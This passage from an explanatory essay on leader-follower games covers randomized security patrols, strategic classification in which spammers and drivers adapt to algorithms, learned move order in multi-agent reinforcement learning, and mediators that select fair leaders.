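The Los Angeles airport model satisfies the condition because each unit covers only one target. The air marshals' schedules do not satisfy it, because marshals have to fly complete tours. A marshal could in principle travel as an ordinary passenger on one leg of a tour, but the attacker would have to believe that the marshal would not intervene in a hijacking on that leg.

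Korzhyk and colleagues also generated games that didn't meet the condition, and in nearly all of them the best commitment was still a Nash strategy. Exceptions were much more common when the attacker could hit several targets at once.

The use of these programs shows that random schedules are practical. It is much harder to tell how well they work, because deterred attacks leave no record, and neither does an attacker's decision whether to watch. The theorem also covers only attackers who know the exact odds and attackers who know nothing about them. An attacker who has watched a few patrols may misjudge the odds, and in the inspection game such a mistake left the leader far worse off than in simultaneous play.

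### Learning programs and the people they judge

The slow retailers lead because they update less often than their rivals. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, proved a general result of this kind for players that learn from experience. They studied programs such as a bank's credit model or an email provider's spam filter, where the people being assessed can change their behaviour to get a better result.

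Zrnic and colleagues showed that whether a learning program or the people it deals with lead depends on how often each side adapts. Earlier researchers had assumed that the program leads and people respond to it. If a provider leaves its spam filter unchanged for months, spammers have time to find the best way around it, so the provider leads. If the provider retrains the filter every few hours and spammers change their emails once a week, the spammers lead. The faster side has time to settle on its best reply between the slower side's changes, so the slower side learns to choose whatever works best after that reply.

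Zrnic and colleagues cite a study by Möhlmann and Zalmanson in which groups of ride-sharing drivers exploited the pricing program by logging off together. The program raised fares in response to the apparent shortage, and the drivers then logged back on.

Both sides may do better if the program follows than if it leads. Zrnic and colleagues proved this for logistic regression, a standard method of predicting yes-or-no outcomes, when people can change their data but not the outcome being predicted. For a simpler example, suppose loan applicants all inflate their credit scores by m points, and the bank deducts c points from every score. Each applicant's payoff is m − c − m²/2, where the last term is the cost of inflating the score. The bank's loss is (m − c)² + m²/10, where the last term reflects the information lost when scores are inflated.

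If the bank leads, applicants choose m = 1 whatever the deduction, so the bank deducts 1. Each applicant's payoff is −0.5 and the bank loses 0.1. Simultaneous play gives the same result. If the applicants lead, they know the bank will deduct whatever they add, so they add nothing and neither side loses anything.

This works only if the applicants act as a group. A single applicant has almost no effect on the bank's deduction, so that person would still gain by inflating their score. Zrnic and colleagues also treat the people as a group. They show that a program can do worse by leading than by following, which doesn't establish that it can do worse by leading than in simultaneous play.

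### One payoff table, two outcomes

*Rethinking Priority Scheduling for Sequential Multi-Agent Decision Making in Stackelberg Games* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) considers programs that learn to work together by moving in turn. It begins with a game whose result depends on who leads. Player 1 chooses the row, and its payoff is listed first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 40, 40 | 0, 0 |
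| Down | 80, 0 | 20, 20 |

If player 1 leads with Up, player 2 answers Left and both get 40. If player 1 leads with Down, player 2 answers Right and both get 20. Player 1 therefore chooses Up. If player 2 leads, player 1 answers either move with Down, so player 2 chooses Right and both get 20.

Simultaneous play also gives each player 20, because Down is always better for player 1. Having player 2 lead is therefore no worse than the Nash equilibrium, but having player 1 lead doubles both payoffs.

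Liu and colleagues' method, HPA, trains one program to choose the order in which the others move and to adjust that order as the situation changes. They tested it in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, where several programs each control some of the joints of a running or walking figure. All the programs receive the same reward. The table compares HPA's average scores with those of STEP, which uses a fixed order, and HAPPO, in which the programs act without seeing each other's moves.

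| Task | HPA | STEP | HAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running figure, two groups of joints | 5,176 | 4,394 | 4,502 |
| Running figure, three groups | 5,345 | 3,898 | 5,100 |
| Walking figure, two groups | 4,532 | 2,845 | 3,461 |
| Walking figure, three groups | 4,232 | 3,451 | 3,785 |

STEP scored lower than HAPPO on every task, so moving in a fixed order did worse than moving simultaneously in this comparison. HPA, which builds on HAPPO, scored 5% to 31% higher than HAPPO. But the methods differ in more than the order of moves, and two other simultaneous-move methods mostly scored lower than STEP.

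Liu and colleagues argue that changing the order usually changes the equilibrium, but the gaps between these scores more likely arise because some orders are easier to learn than others. The programs share one reward, so if they all had the same information and optimized perfectly, they would reach the highest possible reward in any order. Order can still matter a great deal in practice. In one test with STEP, the worst order scored about 1,200, far below the others.

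Finding a good order also becomes harder with more programs, since three programs can move in 6 orders and ten can move in more than 3.6 million. Liu and colleagues reduce the number of possible orders by grouping the joints, but they note that the grouping affects the results.

### Choosing leaders for fairness

Dodwadmath and Maghsudi (2025), in *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, let a mediator choose the leader. The mediator is a separate program whose objective is to maximise the worst-off player's total payoff, and it favours players that have led fairly. Because leading is profitable in these games, a selfish player has a reason to be fair now so that it can lead again.

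One of their tests is a version of Chicken. If the leader goes straight, it gets 7 and the follower gets 2, and if it brakes, both get 6. In their version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the leader gets 2 and the follower gets 1 if the leader cooperates, while the leader gets 3 and the follower gets −2 if the leader defects. Each game lasts four rounds. With two players, these payoffs imply the following totals for the player that does worse.

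| | Chicken | Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| One selfish leader throughout | 8 | −8 |
| Selfish leaders taking turns | 18 | 2 |
| Fair leaders taking turns | 24 | 6 |

With the mediator, the players reached the best possible result in Chicken and came close to it in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The mediator also did better than fixed, rotating or elected leaders. The results were similar with four players.

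In another test, players moved around a grid collecting items. Some items gave 5 to the leader and 1 to the follower, and others gave 4 to each. In the two-player version, a mediator that only looked for the fairest leader did well when one player had no selfish option. When both players had a selfish option, only the full mediator consistently got them to collect the fair items.

Rewarding fair leaders by letting them lead more stops working in the last round, because no later rounds remain. Without a further incentive, the leader in Chicken learned to brake three times and then go straight, which gives it 25 and the follower 20. The full mediator therefore also threatens to transfer payoffs between the players after the last round, so the fair result depends on this threat as well as on the choice of leader.

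These tests cannot show whether having a leader is better than simultaneous play. The rules fix the follower's response to each move, so the payoff tables leave out outcomes such as the leader cooperating and the follower defecting. The method also relies on players wanting to lead. In price competition, where each firm would rather follow, the promise of leading again would give a firm no reason to behave fairly.
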